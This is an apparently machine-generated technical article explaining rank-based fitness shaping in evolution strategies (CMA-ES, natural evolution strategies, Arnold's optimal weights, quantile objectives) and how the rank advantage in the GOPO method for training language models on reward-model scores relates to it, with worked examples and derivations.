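# Rank-Based Fitness Shaping in Evolution Strategies as a Precedent for Ranking Reward-Model Scores

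## What are fitness shaping and reward ranking?

An evolution strategy is an algorithm that optimises a function by repeatedly drawing a random batch of candidate solutions, scoring each one with the function, and shifting its sampling toward the candidates that scored better. A candidate's score is called its fitness. Fitness shaping means transforming the fitness values before the algorithm updates its sampling. In the most common form, the transformed value depends only on the candidate's rank in the batch.

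Reward ranking applies the same operation to the training of language models. A second network, the reward model, gives every answer a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A ranking method keeps the order of the scores and discards their size. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) proposed one such method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), for tasks such as summarisation and chat, which have no checkable right answer.

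### One iteration of an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies are methods for black-box optimisation, in which the optimiser can submit a point to a function and read back a value but has no access to the function's formula or derivatives. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) gives a simulation code as an example of such a function. An engineer might have a program that returns the drag of any wing shape but doesn't show which change to the wing would reduce it. Each call can take a lot of computation, so a search is usually measured by the number of calls it makes.

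The best-known modern evolution strategy is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out an iteration that comes down to four steps:

1. Sample. The algorithm draws λ candidates, the population, from a normal distribution centred on its current mean. The step size σ sets the overall spread of the cloud, and a covariance matrix sets its shape.
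2. Score. The function returns a fitness for each candidate.
3. Sort. The algorithm puts the candidates in order of fitness.
4. Update. The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates. The weights belong to the ranks: the designer chooses them before the search starts, the best candidate gets the largest, and they sum to 1. The algorithm then adjusts the step size and the covariance matrix as well.

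The strategy no longer uses the fitness values after the third step. Suppose the hidden function is f(x) = −(x − 3)², with its maximum at 3, and the current mean is 0. Four samples at −1.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 1.4 score −17.64, −10.89, −6.25 and −2.56. If the strategy averages the best two with equal weights, the mean moves to 0.95. Cubing every score changes the numbers a great deal, but 0.5 and 1.4 are still the best two points, so the mean still moves to 0.95.

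### How ranks replaced raw fitness

Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s, selected candidates by rank from the start. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes the original procedure as evaluating each generation as a batch, keeping the best members and discarding the rest. This is called truncation selection, and it ignores how far above the cut a candidate scores.

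Genetic algorithms, a neighbouring family that usually works on strings of discrete genes, began with raw fitness instead. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the probability that individual i becomes a parent is its share of the total fitness:

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list three problems with fitness-proportional selection. One very fit individual can take over the population early. If nine individuals have fitness 1 and a tenth has fitness 91, the tenth gets 91% of the parent slots. Late in a run, when everyone's fitness is similar, say 100 against 101, selection hardly favours the better individual. The scheme is also highly sensitive to transformations of the fitness function. Adding 1,000 to every fitness in the first example keeps the order the same but cuts the tenth individual's share from 91% to about 11%.

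Baker (1985), in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, proposed allotting offspring by rank to prevent dominant candidates, which Baker called "super individuals", from taking over the population early. The best individual receives a preset number of expected offspring, MAX, the worst receives about 2 − MAX, and the number decreases linearly with rank between them. On a standard test function with many local optima, ranking gave the best final result, averaged over five runs. After 2,000 trials, the population under ranking still had variation in every gene, whereas under proportionate selection nearly half the genes had become fixed at a single value. Ranking was also the slowest method to improve at first, and its results weren't competitive until about the 900th trial.

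These experiments do not quite isolate the effect of ranking, because Baker also used ranking to make selection gentle. With MAX at 2.0, Baker found that ranking itself made the population converge too fast, so the comparisons used a MAX of 1.1, at which the best individual can expect barely more offspring than the average one. Goldberg and Deb reached a compatible conclusion by analysis in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. They credit Baker with bringing ranking into genetic algorithms and attribute its appeal to the even, controllable pressure it puts toward better individuals, since the growth of a class of candidates no longer depends on how the fitness values are distributed. They also analyze Genitor, Darrell Whitley's rank-based algorithm of 1989, in which this pressure is high. Genitor replaces the worst members of the population with offspring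 of parents that it picks by rank. The best candidates multiply unusually fast, and Goldberg and Deb suspect that the resulting premature convergence is one reason Genitor needs large or multiple populations.

The term "fitness shaping" comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that Wierstra and colleagues developed. These algorithms began with the principle of adjusting the sampling distribution along an estimated gradient of expected fitness, using raw fitness values. Ranks were added later to make the algorithm invariant to any order-preserving transformation of the fitness function. Fitness shaping replaces each candidate's fitness with a utility, a fixed number assigned to its rank, which has the same role as the recombination weight in CMA-ES.

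### How a language model gets its scores

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. People, or another AI system, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that answer a beats answer b as a function of the difference between their scores:

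$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. A score difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a wins, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

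In theory, the difference between two reward scores is meaningful, because under the formula it equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A reward model that fitted human choices perfectly would therefore provide meaningful differences as well as an order. The argument for ranking depends on how reward models behave in practice. Choi and colleagues treat it as known that these models are often right about which answer is better, but noisy and poorly calibrated about how much better it is.

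The language model under training is called the policy. Its training pursues a high average reward while a penalty holds it near the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(q, o)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here q is a prompt, o is an answer that the policy π with parameters θ generates, and r is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β is the weight of the penalty on that divergence.

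Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, is a common way to pursue this objective. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of G answers, and the reward model scores them all. Every answer then receives an advantage, a number that says how strongly the update should make the answer more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). GRPO uses the z-score, the answer's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

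$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm also clips the objective, so an answer stops contributing once the update has changed its token probabilities by more than a set margin in the direction the advantage favours.

GOPO leaves the sampling, the clipping and the KL penalty as they are and changes only the advantage:

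$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\mathrm{rank}_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

The best answer has rank 1 and gets +2, the worst has rank G and gets −2, and the others sit at equal intervals between. Choi and colleagues chose the endpoints to match two standard deviations of a standardised variable. With eight answers, the group size in their experiments, neighbouring ranks lie 4/7, or about 0.57, apart. An invented group of five shows how the two advantages differ:

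| Answer | Reward score | Z-score advantage (GRPO) | Rank advantage (GOPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.89 | 2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 2.8 | 0.71 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.89 | −1 |
| E | 0.3 | −1.51 | −2 |

Answers A, B and C are nearly tied, so the z-score pushes all three up by similar amounts. The rank advantage pushes A up twice as much as B and doesn't push C up at all. This is an improvement only if the gap between a 3.0 and a 2.8 from the reward model reflects a real difference in quality. Choi and colleagues say their method amplifies differences that are "small but reliable", but it also amplifies unreliable ones.

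GRPO's z-score already removes the level and overall scale of each group's scores, so its advantages would not change if a reward model doubled every score. GOPO's ranking removes only one more thing, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within the group. The ranking formula also assumes G distinct ranks, which is reasonable for a reward model with continuous scores but not for mathematics problems scored right or wrong, where most answers tie.

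### The two procedures side by side

The kinship is clearest in the update rules. Natural evolution strategies, before any shaping, estimate their gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} f(z_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z_k \mid \theta)$$

where each z is a candidate and π is the distribution from which the algorithm draws it. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, the gradient for one prompt in GRPO or GOPO is

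$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Both sums take the direction that would make a sample more likely and multiply it by a number that reflects how good the sample was. Fitness shaping puts a function of rank in place of f, and GOPO puts one in place of the z-score. As an operation on the formula, it is the same substitution. The settings around the formula differ:

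| | Evolution strategy | Reward ranking (GOPO) |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm samples | Parameter vectors, each a complete candidate solution | Answers, all from one model with one set of parameters |
| Where the scores come from | The function to be optimised | A reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgement |
| What competes for rank | The whole population, on one objective | The G answers to one prompt |
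| Rankings per update | One | One for each prompt |
| What the update moves | The mean and spread of the sampling distribution | The weights of the language model |
| What acts besides the ranking | In the basic scheme, nothing | A KL penalty toward the reference policy |

Choi and colleagues rank the answers to each prompt separately. At each training step they draw 128 prompts and eight answers to each, so the 1,024 answers form 128 separate rankings. An answer with a score of 5 gets −2 if the other seven answers to its prompt scored higher, while an answer with a score of −3 gets +2 if it scored highest in its group. The ranking therefore discards any comparison of scores between prompts. An evolution strategy loses no such information, because it evaluates all its candidates on the same function.

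In black-box optimisation, fitness is by definition the quantity the user wants to improve, so an evolution strategy that discards magnitudes discards accurate information about it, at least when the function is free of noise. A reward model's score is an estimate, so part of what GOPO discards may be error.

### Three classical reasons, and the sense in which they are a precedent

Three reasons for ranking fitness recur in the case for evolution strategies.

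- Invariance: a monotone transformation, meaning any strictly increasing function applied to the scores, leaves every update exactly as it was, so a strategy that does well on f does equally well on f³.
- Robustness to outliers: a candidate with an extreme score can count for no more than its rank allows.
- Stable step sizes: because the weights are constants, the length of an update does not swell or shrink with the scale of the fitness values.

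Ollivier and colleagues, who build their framework on invariance, remark that evolution strategies were already invariant under transformations of the objective function f, but that researchers did not always see this as an advantage.

Choi and colleagues' leading argument for ranks is that a reward model learns from comparisons, so the policy should too. Classical fitness shaping has no counterpart to this argument, because a simulation code does not learn its output from people's choices between pairs. Choi and colleagues also briefly address the classical concerns, noting that standardised rewards can still be sensitive to outliers and claiming that ranks make learning more stable.

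GOPO also does not present itself as a descendant of evolution strategies, and its reference list contains no papers on CMA-ES or natural evolution strategies. The older field is a precedent because its researchers had already replaced raw scores with ranks, given reasons for doing so, and gained experience with the method. Those reasons can be tested on reward-model scores.

One item on the list, the 2014 article *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, does come close. It starts from a method by Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, which uses CMA-ES to search for good decision policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues observe that the evolution strategy uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their estimated rewards. They therefore drop numerical rewards and rank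 policies by pairwise comparisons of sample runs, with medical treatment in mind, where it is hard to assign a number to a patient's death. Choi and colleagues cite the article for its use of ordinal feedback and do not mention its use of an evolution strategy. Pairwise preferences between policies can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues had to rank each policy by how many others it beats. Reward ranking avoids this problem because a reward model gives every answer a single number, and sorting answers by those numbers cannot produce a circle.

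## How do evolution strategies turn a ranking into an update?

An evolution strategy assigns a fixed weight to each rank. It multiplies each candidate's displacement from the current mean by the weight for its rank, then sums the products to get the update to the mean. CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies both use this rule, but they have different derivations and slightly different weights.

### The mean update in CMA-ES

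Take the function from the first section again, f(x) = −(x − 3)², with the current mean at 0 and a step size of 1. Suppose the strategy draws eight candidates. Sorted from best to worst, they are 1.6, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.5. (Eight is the default population size of CMA-ES for a problem with five parameters. One parameter keeps the arithmetic short.)

The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ candidates:

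$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i \, x_{i:\lambda}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_\mu > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i = 1$$

The subscript i:λ means "the i-th best of λ". By default μ is half the population, and Hansen gives the weights a logarithmic shape:

$$w_i \;\propto\; \ln\frac{\lambda + 1}{2} - \ln i$$

For λ = 8, the four raw values are 1.504, 0.811, 0.405 and 0.118. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.530, 0.286, 0.143 and 0.041. The mean moves from 0 to about 1.23 (0.530 × 1.6 + 0.286 × 1.0 + 0.143 × 0.6 + 0.041 × 0.2). Equal weights on the same four candidates would move it only to 0.85.

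Because the weights sum to 1, the same update can also take the form of a step away from the old mean:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + c_m \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i \,(x_{i:\lambda} - m)$$

The learning rate c_m is normally 1, which makes the two formulas identical. Hansen notes that a smaller value can help on noisy functions because it lets the strategy spread its test points more widely without lengthening the move.

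Unequal weights raise the question of how many candidates the average really draws on. Hansen's measure is the effective selection mass:

$$\mu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i^2}$$

The effective selection mass is μ when the weights are equal and 1 when the best candidate takes all the weight. The default weights at λ = 8 give about 2.6, so averaging four candidates with these weights reduces random scatter about as well as a plain average of 2.6 independent ones. If the fitness values were pure noise, the ranks would be random and the mean would on average stay where it was, with a typical jitter of σ/√2.6, or 0.62σ. Hansen's rule of thumb is that an effective selection mass near λ/4 indicates reasonable weights. Concentrating weight on the top ranks makes the average follow the best candidates more closely but also adds sampling noise.

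### The search gradient

Natural evolution strategies start from an objective. The algorithm draws its candidates z from a distribution π with parameters θ, and it tries to raise the expected fitness of a draw:

$$J(\theta) = \int f(z)\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz$$

The difficulty is that f is a black box, so nobody can differentiate it. But f does not depend on θ. Only the sampling distribution does, and its formula is known. The gradient therefore passes inside the integral and acts on π alone:

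$$\nabla_\theta J = \int f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz = \int f(z)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(z \mid \theta)}{\pi(z \mid \theta)}\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\big]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by π. The last step uses the fact that the derivative of log π is π's derivative divided by π, which is why Wierstra and colleagues call the identity the log-likelihood trick. The result is an expectation over draws from π, so an average over the λ candidates estimates it. That average is the update rule that the first section compared with those of GRPO and GOPO.

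For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the log-derivative with respect to the mean is (z − m)/σ², so the search gradient weights each candidate's displacement from the mean by its fitness. In the example, the eight candidates give an estimate of about 4.9, and the exact value is 6.

Dividing by σ² causes trouble near an optimum, because σ has to shrink to locate the optimum precisely, and the gradient then grows without limit. Wierstra and colleagues show that the plain search gradient can't precisely locate the peak of even a one-dimensional quadratic function. They instead follow the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the sampling distribution (in KL divergence) rather than the parameters. They compute it by multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the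 distribution is to each parameter. For the mean, that inverse is σ², which cancels the division. The update to the mean is then a weighted sum of displacements z − m, as in CMA-ES. CMA-ES uses recombination weights, while a natural evolution strategy without fitness shaping uses raw fitness values as the weights.

### Utilities in place of fitness

Fitness shaping removes this last difference. The utility of the k-th best candidate is

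$$u_k = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2} + 1) - \log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} \max\!\big(0,\; \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2} + 1) - \log j\big)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The fraction is nearly the same as the CMA-ES weight, but uses λ/2 + 1 instead of (λ + 1)/2. It is positive in the upper half of the ranking and zero in the lower half, and its values sum to 1. Wierstra and colleagues chose it to make comparison with CMA-ES easy.

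Subtracting 1/λ makes the utilities sum to zero. This doesn't change the update on average, because the log-derivative has an expected value of zero over draws from π. A constant subtracted from every candidate's utility is called a baseline, and it affects only the variance of the estimate. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (Sun, Schaul and colleagues, 2009) computes the baseline that minimises this variance.

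Tim Salimans and colleagues popularised a simpler set of numbers in 2017, when they used evolution strategies to train neural networks for reinforcement learning. Their centred ranks fall in a straight line from 0.5 for the best candidate to −0.5 for the worst:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{k - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) still describes fitness shaping, for instance by rank, as the usual practice in this line of work.

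GOPO's rank advantage is this formula multiplied by four. The constant factor changes the size of the raw update but not the answers' relative contributions to it. The table shows both sets of numbers for the eight candidates and two monotone transformations of the fitness.

| Rank | Candidate x | Fitness f | f³ | e^f | Utility (NES) | Centred rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −1.96 | −7.53 | 0.141 | 0.369 | 0.500 |
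| 2 | 1.0 | −4.00 | −64 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −5.76 | −191 | 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −7.84 | −482 | 0.00039 | −0.057 | 0.071 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −9.61 | −888 | 0.000067 | −0.125 | −0.071 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −12.25 | −1,838 | 0.0000048 | −0.125 | −0.214 |
| 7 | −0.9 | −15.21 | −3,519 | 0.00000025 | −0.125 | −0.357 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −20.25 | −8,304 | 0.0000000016 | −0.125 | −0.500 |

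Cubing the fitness values widens the gaps at the bottom of the list, and exponentiating them gives the top candidate almost all of the total fitness. Neither changes the order, so the last two columns stay the same. With the NES utilities and a learning rate of 1, the mean moves to about 1.13 for f, f³ and e^f. The search gradient on raw fitness, however, is about 4.9 for f, about 2,040 for f³ and about 0.03 for e^f.

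An update can be a weighted average without using ranks. Ackermann and Peluchetti describe Optimization via Integration, which weights each candidate in proportion to the exponential of its fitness, usually after dividing the fitness by the batch's standard deviation. The best of the eight candidates above would get a weight of about 0.31 if fitness is f and 0.19 if it is f³. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the weights the same when the units change, but not when the relative spacing of the scores changes.

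In 2011 Wierstra and colleagues required the absolute values of the utilities to sum to 1, so that the choice of utilities would not interfere with the learning rate, but their formula does not always satisfy this. At λ = 8 the absolute values sum to about 1.11, and for large populations the sum approaches 1.21. The requirement holds when every candidate in the upper half has a utility of zero or more, as at λ = 4. At λ = 8 the fourth-best candidate gets 0.068 from the fraction, but the formula then subtracts 0.125, which makes its utility slightly negative. The 2014 journal version by Wierstra and colleagues keeps the formula but omits the requirement. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because at λ = 8 lowering the learning rate by a tenth would have the same effect as rescaling the utilities.

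### What the shape of the weights decides

Once ranks replace the fitness values, the utilities the designer assigns to them determine how strongly the strategy prefers one rank to the next. The NES utilities give the best of eight candidates about two thirds of the total positive utility, while centred ranks give it 44%. The NES utilities are also equal across the lower half, so each of those candidates pushes the mean away in proportion to its displacement alone. Under centred ranks, the worst candidate pushes the mean away seven times as hard per unit of displacement as the fifth-best.

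Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, make this choice adjustable by replacing λ/2 + 1 with λ/ν + 1 in the utility formula. They use ν = 2, which gives the original formula. With ν = 4 and eight candidates, only the best two get positive utilities (0.605 and 0.145), and the other six share −0.125. With ν = 1, all eight utilities differ, from 0.190 down to −0.108. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a different shape, linear above the median rank and zero below it. They regard the choice as arbitrary, one more parameter to tune.

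The best shape can be derived mathematically in one idealised case, the sphere model, which is a round bowl whose height is the squared distance to the optimum. Arnold's *Optimal Weighted Recombination* (2005) analyses this model in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Arnold's 2006 journal article, *Weighted multirecombination evolution strategies*, derives optimal weights for it.

The argument begins by splitting each random displacement into a part that points toward the optimum and a part at right angles to it. In very high dimensions all displacements have nearly the same length relative to their size, so only the part toward the optimum distinguishes one candidate from another. That part follows a standard normal distribution, in units of σ. The k-th best candidate is therefore the one with the k-th largest of λ standard normal draws. Write E_k for the expected value of that draw.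 With suitable scaling for dimension and distance, the expected gain of one update is

$$\Delta = \sigma \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} w_k E_k \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} w_k^2$$

The first term is progress toward the optimum, and the second is the cost of the sideways scatter that the average still contains. Choosing the best σ for a given set of weights leaves

$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k E_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

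This ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the E_k. For eight candidates, the optimal weights are 1.42, 0.85, 0.47 and 0.15 for the upper half and -0.15, -0.47, -0.85 and -1.42 for the lower half. Arnold's result also explains why a ranking can do so well without the fitness values. The strategy draws its candidates from a normal distribution, so we can estimate in advance how far forward the best of eight will lie, and its optimal weight is that expected distance.

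Arnold compared the gain formula with simulated runs of ten candidates in 40 and 400 dimensions and found good agreement as long as the dimension was high enough. Dividing the maximal gain by λ gives the gain per function evaluation, which measures efficiency when evaluations dominate the cost. Putting the weights discussed so far into the formula at λ = 8 gives the following values:

| Weights | Gain per evaluation |
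|---|---|
| Best four candidates, equal weights | 0.13 |
| Best two candidates, equal weights | 0.16 |
| CMA-ES default, upper half only | 0.19 |
| NES utilities | 0.29 |
| Centred ranks | 0.37 |
| Arnold's optimum | 0.37 |

For comparison, the oldest evolution strategy, which mutates a single parent and keeps the better of the two, reaches 0.202 on the same model. Strategies that average the best candidates with equal weights approach that figure but don't exceed it. Centred ranks come within about 1% of the optimum because a straight line closely fits the expected normal draws at this population size. The CMA-ES weights ignore the lower half of the ranking, which limits them to at most half the optimal gain, and they almost reach that limit.

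On the sphere, then, the lower half of the ranking holds as much usable information as the upper half, but CMA-ES does not use it when moving the mean. Arnold suspects its designers realised that the opposite of a bad direction is not always good. If the mean is at 2.9 and the optimum at 3, a candidate at 4.5 is bad, but so is its mirror image at 1.3. This can matter on an ordinary problem with a handful of parameters, but it hardly matters in infinitely many dimensions, because a single sample almost never overshoots in the direction of the optimum.

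CMA-ES does use negative weights to adapt the covariance matrix. The objection doesn't apply there because the update depends on the outer product of a displacement with itself, which is the same for a displacement and its opposite. A bad candidate therefore narrows the sampling distribution in both directions along its displacement.

Part of Arnold's result extends beyond the sphere. According to *Quality gain analysis of the weighted recombination evolution strategy on general convex* (2020), the optimal weights on any convex quadratic function do not depend on its Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. The best weights for a round bowl are therefore also the best for a stretched one, at least in the limit that the analysis covers.

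Experience with natural evolution strategies suggests that the exact shape of the weights matters less than the table implies. Wierstra and colleagues found that performance did not depend on their choice of utilities, provided that the utilities were based only on rank and never favoured a worse candidate over a better one. They name a linear function as an alternative, but report no controlled comparison alongside these remarks. Arnold's figures also assume that each set of weights always uses its ideal step size, which a real strategy has to find by adaptation. A designer can probably use any sensible decreasing weights and lose only a moderate factor in speed.

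### Ranking in separate batches

An evolution strategy normally ranks its whole population in one list, while GOPO ranks the answers to each prompt separately. Lenc and colleagues tried something between the two when they trained image classifiers with a natural evolution strategy. They spread populations of tens of thousands of candidates over many machines. To save time, each machine ranked only its own candidates, computed utilities and an update from that ranking, and sent the update to a central machine, which averaged the updates from all the machines. They report that ranking in separate batches had "surprisingly little effect" on final performance.

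Performance depended on whether the candidates in one ranking faced the same test. Lenc and colleagues scored each candidate on a small batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, performance suffered when candidates in the same generation saw different images, and they suspect that the differences between batches added variance to the fitness values. The best arrangement gave all candidates on one machine the same images but varied the images between machines. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, varying the images from candidate to candidate worked better. The CIFAR-10 arrangement has the same structure as GOPO's, with a batch of images in place of a prompt. In both, candidates are ranked only against others that faced the same task, and the update averages over the tasks.

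## What does a rank-based method optimise?

When fixed utilities replace the fitness values, a natural evolution strategy no longer follows the gradient of expected fitness. Ollivier and colleagues found that it follows the gradient of an expected quantile, or of some increasing function of it. For GOPO the corresponding quantity is a win rate, the chance that a new answer outscores an answer from the pre-update policy. A method can raise the expected quantile or the win rate while lowering the average fitness or score.

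### Fitness as a quantile

The quantile of a candidate x is the share of the current search distribution that it outscores:

$$q_\theta(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim P_\theta}\big(f(x') < f(x)\big)$$

Ollivier and colleagues minimise f, so they count the better points in their formulas. Here, higher is better throughout. They replace f(x) with w(q(x)), where w is a non-decreasing function called the selection scheme. The utilities in the previous section are the finite-sample version of this, since a candidate's rank in a sample of λ estimates its quantile. Tied points each get the average of w over the range of quantiles they jointly occupy.

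A candidate's quantile depends on the current search distribution. On the function f(x) = −(x − 3)², a candidate at 1.0 has a fitness of −4 at every stage of the search. With the mean at 0 and a step size of 1, it outscores 84% of the distribution, so the algorithm would reinforce it. The NES utilities moved the mean to about 1.13 in the earlier example, and from there the same candidate outscores only 45%, which puts it slightly below the median.

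The algorithm therefore climbs a function that it redefines at every iteration. At time t it takes the quantiles under the current parameters θᵗ, holds them fixed, and follows the gradient of

$$J(\theta \mid \theta^t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\theta}\big[\,w(q_{\theta^t}(x))\,\big]$$

The quantiles have to stay fixed during the step, because the gradient would always be zero if they moved with θ. A random draw from a distribution without ties is equally likely to land at any quantile of that distribution, so the average of w(q) would be the same for every θ.

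Ollivier and colleagues also prove that the sampled, ranked update converges to this gradient as the population grows. The ordinary law of large numbers isn't enough to prove this, because each candidate's weight depends on the whole sample. Their proof gives no explicit population size, and they presume that a guarantee would need more candidates than people typically use.

### Progress on a moving objective

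A gradient step raises J as measured from the old distribution, but this doesn't establish progress because J is redefined for the new distribution. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, point out that two distributions can each score higher than the other when the other's quantiles define J. A proof of progress needs a fixed quantity that improves at every step. Expected fitness is a poor candidate because cubing the fitness preserves the ranking of solutions but can change which of two distributions has the higher mean.

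For truncation selection, a quantile of the fitness serves the purpose. Suppose the selection scheme gives weight 1/α to the best fraction α of the distribution and zero to the rest, and let c be the cut-off, the fitness that a draw exceeds with probability α. Ollivier and colleagues showed that c never falls in the limit of infinitely small steps. Akimoto and Ollivier extended the result to steps of realistic length. Their theorem says that c does not fall at any learning rate η with 0 < η ≤ 1, provided that the population is infinite and that the update has the following form, with a unique solution:

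$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \Big\{ (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{\theta^t}}[\ln p_\theta(x)] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{\theta^t}}[\,w(q_{\theta^t}(x)) \ln p_\theta(x)\,] \Big\}$$

The first term is largest when the distribution stays where it is, and the second is largest when the distribution best fits the selected points. For exponential families, which include normal distributions, this update is the same as the natural-gradient step when the parameters are the distribution's expected values (for a normal distribution, the mean and the second moment). The cut-off strictly rises unless the distribution has stopped moving or the new distribution puts positive probability on points whose fitness is exactly c.

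The proof has three steps:

1. With truncation weights, J(θ | θᵗ) is the probability that a draw from the distribution with parameters θ lands in the old top fraction, divided by α. It equals 1 before the update. If it exceeds 1 afterwards, more than a fraction α of the new distribution lies above the old cut-off, so the cut-off has risen.
2. Because the logarithm is concave, ln J is at least as large as the gain in the second expectation in the formula, the weighted log-likelihood of the selected points.
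3. Any move away from the old distribution lowers the first expectation. The update maximises the sum, so it moves only if the gain in the second expectation more than makes up for that loss.

The argument also gives a minimum rate of progress. The new distribution lands in the old top fraction with probability at least

$$\alpha \, \exp\!\Big( \tfrac{1-\eta}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta^t} \,\|\, P_{\theta^{t+1}}) \Big)$$

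In one example, fitness increases steadily with x, the distribution is normal with σ held at 1, the best quarter of points is selected, and η = 0.5. The selected points lie 1.27 above the mean on average, so the mean moves up by 0.64. Under the bound, at least 31% of the new distribution must lie above the old cut-off, and the actual share is 48%.

The permitted learning rates don't depend on f, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the longest safe step depends on how sharply the function curves. Akimoto and Ollivier also prove a version for a simplified CMA-ES, with separate learning rates for the mean and the covariance matrix. For finite populations, the cut-off improves with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows, but how large the population must be depends on the function and the current state of the search. The result doesn't cover populations of ten or fewer, which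 are common in practice. It also doesn't rule out premature convergence, in which the cut-off keeps improving while the distribution shrinks around a poor point.

A companion theorem in the same paper shows that expected fitness improves at every learning rate up to 1 if fitness is never negative and the weights are proportional to it. The choice of weights is therefore also a choice of objective, since truncation guarantees progress on a quantile and proportional weights guarantee progress on the mean.

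### The win rate behind the rank advantage

The Choi and colleagues formula for the rank advantage turns into a statement about quantiles in a few lines. Fix one prompt, and let q be the share of the current policy's answers to it that a given answer outscores, assuming no ties. The answer's rank minus 1 is the number of answers in its group that beat it. The other G − 1 answers are independent draws from the current policy, and each beats it with probability 1 − q. The expected advantage is therefore

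$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid o] = 2 - \frac{4}{G-1}\,(G-1)(1-q) = 4\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

The group size G affects only the variance of the advantage, not its mean. The variance is 16q(1 − q)/(G − 1). In a group of eight, the policy's median answer has an expected advantage of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.76. An answer that outscores 90% of the policy's answers has an expected advantage of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

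Inserting this into the policy gradient, and leaving out clipping, the KL term and the division by answer length, gives the expected update for the prompt:

$$4\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(q_{\text{old}}(o) - \tfrac12)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] = 4\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[q_{\text{old}}(o)\big] \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$$

The constant ½ drops out for the same reason that any baseline does. The remaining expectation is the probability that the reward model scores an answer from the policy under training above one from a frozen copy of the current policy. GOPO thus performs gradient ascent on this win rate, averaged over prompts with equal weight. Each update starts from a win rate of exactly one half, because the two policies are then identical.

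This is the quantile objective of Ollivier and colleagues with a linear selection scheme. Its advantage over truncation or logarithmic weights is that the expected update follows the win-rate gradient at any group size, even G = 2. With nonlinear weights, as Akimoto and Ollivier note, the expected update from a small population follows the gradient for a different selection scheme.

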